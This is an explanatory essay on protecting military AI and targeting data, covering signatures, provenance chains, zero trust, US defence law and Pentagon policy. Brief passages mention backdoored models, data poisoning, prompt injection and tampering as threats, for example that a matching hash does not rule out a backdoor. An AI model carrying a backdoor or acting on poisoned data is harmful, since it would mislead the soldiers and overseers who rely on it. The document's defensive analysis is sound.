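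Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. Suppose a scout reports a rocket launcher at easting 48210, northing 73655. A simple cipher adds a secret digit to each digit of the message and drops the tens. If the secret digit for the 6 in the northing is 8, the radio sends 4, because 6 + 8 = 14. The receiver subtracts 8 from 4, adds 10 because the result is negative, and recovers the 6.

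Encryption can hide a message without protecting it from alteration. Suppose the digit for hundreds of metres north in a launcher's reported position is 6. The sender adds a secret key digit, 8, and transmits only the last digit of the sum, 4. An enemy who intercepts the 4 can add 3 and send 7 without knowing the key or the true position. The receiver subtracts 8, counting back from 0 to 9, and places the launcher 300 metres too far north. Modern ciphers are much more complicated, but some widely used ones also combine the message with a secret stream and share this weakness. Designers therefore add a separate check that the message is unaltered.

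### A signed coordinate

A cryptographic hash condenses a message into a short code. A toy version for a numerical position multiplies the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. For the position 48210 73655, the sum is 236, so the code is the remainder, 5.

A hash alone doesn't stop an intruder, who can change the position and calculate a new hash to match. To prevent this, the scout's device signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the device. In the toy version the private key is 7:

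signature = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

Here "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, 3:

14³ mod 33 = 5

The receiver compares this 5 with the hash of the position that arrived. If an enemy has changed the northing from 73655 to 73955, that hash is 29 and doesn't match.

| What arrives | Hash of the position | Hash from the signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
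| Original position, launcher still there | 5 | 5 | Accepted |
| One digit changed | 29 | 5 | Rejected |
| Original position, launcher gone | 5 | 5 | Accepted |

The toy version is easy to break. About one position in 33 has the hash 5, and anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real systems use much larger numbers to make both attacks impractical.

The third row would be the same with real numbers. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scout was right or that the launcher is still there. Similarly, a matching hash would not have shown that the Minab record was out of date.

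An enemy can record a genuine position report and send it again three days later. The usual defence is to sign the time and a serial number together with the position, so the receiver can refuse old or repeated messages. Target records could also expire. A launcher's position might be valid for an hour and a building's use for a year, after which somebody would have to check it again. A one-year limit would keep most buildings whose use had changed off a target list, but it would also block many records that were still correct.

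### Provenance chains and zero trust

A provenance record can use the same tools to protect the full history of a piece of data. The drone signs its photograph as the first entry. The analyst who labels it "launcher" signs a second entry, which includes the hash of the first. The program that puts the launcher on a map signs a third, which includes the hash of the second. If an intruder later replaces the photograph, its hash will no longer match the one in the analyst's entry, and the intruder can't repair the mismatch without the analyst's key.

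An attacker can still delete the latest entries in a hash-chained log. If the last entry is a correction, such as "decoy, made of wood", no later entry refers to it, so deleting it leaves no mismatch. Keeping a copy of the latest hash on another computer exposes the deletion.

Engineers can check a training set or a finished model by comparing its hash with the supplier's signed hash. A match shows that they have the files the supplier signed, but the hash will also match if those files already contained a backdoor.

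Zero trust controls access to data by checking every request. Many older networks check users when they log in and largely trust them after that. When an officer on a zero-trust network asks for a target list, the network verifies his identity, checks that his tablet is registered and its software is up to date, and confirms that his unit and duties entitle him to the list. It then opens only that list and logs the request. If he asks for the patrol schedule a minute later, the network repeats the checks. In the Army's prototype command network, by contrast, any authorised user could open everything.

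These checks limit what an intruder can do with one stolen password. They wouldn't have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because the analyst was presumably authorized to send it.

### Captured keys and weak radio links

An enemy who captures a scout's device also gets its private key unless the device erases it in time. The enemy can then sign false positions that every receiver will accept. Headquarters can revoke the key, but only after somebody notices the loss, and units out of radio contact will keep accepting it until they receive the revocation. Giving each device its own key limits the damage but requires issuing and replacing many more keys.

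Signatures also use bandwidth on slow radio links. The table assumes a link speed of 2,400 bits per second and an error rate of one bit in 10,000.

| Message | Length | Sending time | Chance of arriving without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position alone | 160 bits | 0.07 seconds | 98% |
| With a common short signature | 672 bits | 0.28 seconds | 94% |
| With a signature of 2,420 bytes | 19,520 bits | 8.1 seconds | 14% |

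The last row uses the smallest signature in ML-DSA, an American standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A single wrong bit makes verification fail. Real radios do much better than the table's results because they add error-correcting codes that repair most such errors, but the codes lengthen the message further. A longer transmission also gives the enemy more time to locate the sender.

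Rejecting a garbled message is usually right, since a receiver without the check might accept a wrong position. But verification can also reject sound data. Keys expire, and a receiver whose clock is wrong may treat a valid key as expired or a new message as old. Many military clocks get their time from GPS, so jamming the satellite signal can eventually cause receivers to reject valid messages that are unrelated to navigation.

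Zero trust has a similar problem when a tablet can't reach the computer that grants permissions. The network can refuse the request, which leaves a platoon without its map, or accept the permissions stored on the tablet, even though they may be out of date.

Somebody also has to decide what the soldier sees when a message fails a check. If the software discards a message about a real launcher, he may never learn of it. If the software displays failed messages marked "unverified", and nearly all of them are genuine but damaged by a poor link, he will learn to ignore the mark. An enemy could encourage this by jamming a link just enough to make genuine messages fail.

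### Sections 1512 and 1513

None of these tools helps if nobody has to use them. The main rules differ a good deal in whom they bind.

| Rule | Binding on | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 of the 2026 defence act | The Pentagon | Congress, through a report from the Pentagon |
| Section 1513 of the same act | The Pentagon now, contractors after a change to purchasing rules | Congress, and later whoever assesses the contractors |
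| Allied guidance on AI data security | Nobody | Nobody |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's own organisations | Pentagon testers and senior officials |

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on US defence policy, took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the first provision in full. The provision required the defence secretary to introduce a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover model tampering, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and several other threats. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, so that systems withstand "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The secretary then had to review how well existing practices work and report to the armed services committees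 by 31 August.

No public evidence seems to show whether the Pentagon met either deadline. The law doesn't require it to publish the report, so the committees may know more than outsiders do.

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary must write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and then change the purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute names it only in section 1513.

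The framework has no deadline, though the secretary had to send Congress a progress update within 180 days. Section 1513 places no duty on any contractor until the purchasing rules change. It also requires the secretary to weigh the benefit of each added rule against how much it would slow AI down, so a contractor who wants lighter rules can cite the law.

The framework should build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an existing scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, notes that the Pentagon finalised CMMC only in autumn 2025. He expects the AI rules to influence security standards well beyond defence, because the Pentagon buys so much. But the Pentagon is already reforming CMMC. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that officials were still working through contractors'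 comments in September.

Two smaller provisions of the act affect the people who check the department's systems. One requires a certification to Congress before the secretary can eliminate certain red teams, which test the department's own systems by attacking them. The other sets mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise cloud systems.

Section 1515 gives the Pentagon a year to add AI to the cybersecurity training of soldiers and civilian staff. In November 2026, a senior official described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in training, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). Those plans are for cybersecurity specialists, while the law covers a much wider group.

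Progress on software has been more visible. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-written change that affects security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to produce or test the software. If a model later proves to have a backdoor, staff can use this provenance record to find the programs it helped to write.

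### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defence act could go further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises a proposed programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Had the programme existed in the spring of 2026, it might have warned other commands about the false report on the Chinese ship months before the story reached CNN. The bill would also add at least three weapon platforms to a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring for cyberattacks.

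None of this is law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Congress returning after the November elections with little time to agree on the act and with large disputes over spending and Iran.

### Allied guidance and European rules

*AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance that recommends hashes and signatures, covers the subject most directly but is the least binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, and they do not have to report whether they did.

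The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually becomes unlike its training data, as when tanks acquire new camouflage. Because drift involves change over time, it is closer to data currency than anything in sections 1512 and 1513. But data can be out of date without drift, since a ten-year-old record can still be exactly the kind the system expects.

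Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) lists the British, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies among the guidance's co-authors. The guidance is therefore British advice too, and is equally voluntary in Britain. The British defence ministry also has its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 of November 2024, which binds its staff and is enforced internally. NATO's principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, call for testing an AI system's security throughout its life. They are political commitments, and each member decides how to apply them.

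### Directive 3000.09 on jamming, decoys and tampering

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, includes enemy interference in its definition of failure, listing cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Weapons must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, and those that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Relevant staff must be able to audit the AI weapons' data sources, a requirement that Scharre (2023) notes was new in that version.

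An autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further human action, generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Before it enters service, the officials must confirm that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings and in "data inputs". A substantial change in the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review. Putting tyres on bombers could count as such a change, though under the directive officials judge what is substantial. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data.

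The three officials and the testers who advise them work for the Pentagon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case.

Much of the technology in use falls outside that review. A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen, like many in Ukraine, counts as semi-autonomous, so an American equivalent would need ordinary testing but no senior approval. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. That appears to exclude the Maven targeting software and the Army's command network, although a false entry in either could send a missile to the wrong building. The House bill would extend the policy to systems that recommend or "materially influence" decisions about force.

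In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. He also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to draw up baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods. Those deadlines passed on 3 September and 3 October, apparently without any public announcement of results. Some of the work may be classified or still under review.

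The memorandum defines AI security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. An outdated target record can have all three.

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favors faster adoption or more caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a government becoming more careful with AI. There is evidence for both readings, since the agencies got the same 120 days to speed up purchases of new models and to write the security practices for them.

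### "Speed wins"

In a strategy memo that Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The department wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's chief AI officer must justify the refusal within seven days. Leaders will receive monthly reports that rank projects by speed and impact.

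The strategy lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the possible "blockers". An authorisation to operate is an official's formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable, like the one Chiulli had to make about the Army's prototype. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying such barriers now count as "operational risks".

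The board therefore can't cancel section 1512. But Congress left the Pentagon to write the details of the policy it ordered, so the board might be able to waive a testing standard that exists only in that policy. Directive 3000.09 is also the Pentagon's own rule. How the board has used its power isn't public, so the danger to security checks is possible but not established.

The strategy does require data releases to follow security guidelines, and Lawfare identifies cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, though it doubts that the Pentagon will carry out a separate framework for assessing AI models as cautiously as Congress wrote it. The strategy's timetable is harder to reconcile with thorough testing. DARPA's SABER programme allows nine months for a single exercise in attacking a battlefield AI system. A model that arrives within 30 days can go through code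 scans and a standard set of attacks, but nobody can examine it as closely as SABER does.

People may also be doing less of the checking. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor them. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is currently always involved in critical decisions.

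### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to faults

The case for fast approval is strongest for defensive weapons. Soldiers facing nightly drone attacks can die while an office in Washington reviews the system that would have protected them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes September 2026 instructions telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The services must generally accept one another's safety reviews, and a system that appears to pose low or manageable risk in testing can get interim approval while the paperwork continues.

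A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a system would save two soldiers a month, and that it may contain a fault that would eventually kill 100 people. A review that is certain to find the fault saves more lives than it costs if

chance of a fault × 100 > 2 × months of delay

A six-month review results in 12 deaths, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 12%. A two-week scan results in one death and is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%. Quick checks are therefore easy to justify even in war, while the case for long ones depends on how likely a serious fault is. A fault is more likely to do harm if an enemy is looking for one.

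For a planning tool in peacetime, the left side may be just as large, but almost nobody dies during the delay. Supporters of speed reply that war may come before the review ends, and that an army that has never practised with a tool will use it badly. This is a fair reason to let soldiers train with an unfinished system, but a weaker reason to fill it with real targets.

Security checks also don't always take long. If the Army's account of how quickly it fixed its prototype is accurate, Chiulli's memo caused very little delay and may have kept an intruder out.

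The other argument is that skipping a check reduces trust later, and soldiers can't fight effectively with equipment they don't trust enough to use. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. Experience in Ukraine gives this argument some support. Gunners stopped using Excalibur after it began to miss, and Skydio had to regain the trust of troops whose drones had failed under jamming.

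But both of those products failed visibly. A system with poor access controls may work well for years, and soldiers who don't know about the missing check will trust it. They will lose that trust only if an attack succeeds and they find out. An official who skips the check may have moved to another post by then, which makes the later harm easy to ignore.

### Who sees the results

On 14 October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the GAO, published a report on the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI, which includes testing and monitoring. The report is the best recent evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own rules. According to Military Times, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April, and the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

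The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it entered service, and six had identified risks in using their projects in real operations. Some projects were at an early stage, when not knowing is more excusable, and ten projects can't represent more than 300. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguishes from a binding instruction. However, Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the same programme, so the programme's unfinished parts also weaken a binding rule.

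These figures measure whether people have done the work, but they are weak evidence of whether it stops attacks. The mathematics of hashes and signatures is well tested, and a changed digit makes verification fail. But there seems to be no public comparison of how often attacks succeed against military AI systems with and without the required measures. The monitoring demonstration for weapon platforms may supply some evidence, and its first report to Congress is due in 2027.

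Soldiers would see little of that evidence. The reports under sections 1512 and 1513 go to congressional committees, and the testing methods that Trump ordered go to White House officials. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to informing users. It requires a weapon's display to give clear feedback on the system's status, and it requires training to cover what an enemy might do to the system. But it doesn't require the display to show whether incoming data passed a check. A gunner's tablet could verify every signature and still show the same red symbol for a position signed a minute ago and one that nobody signed.
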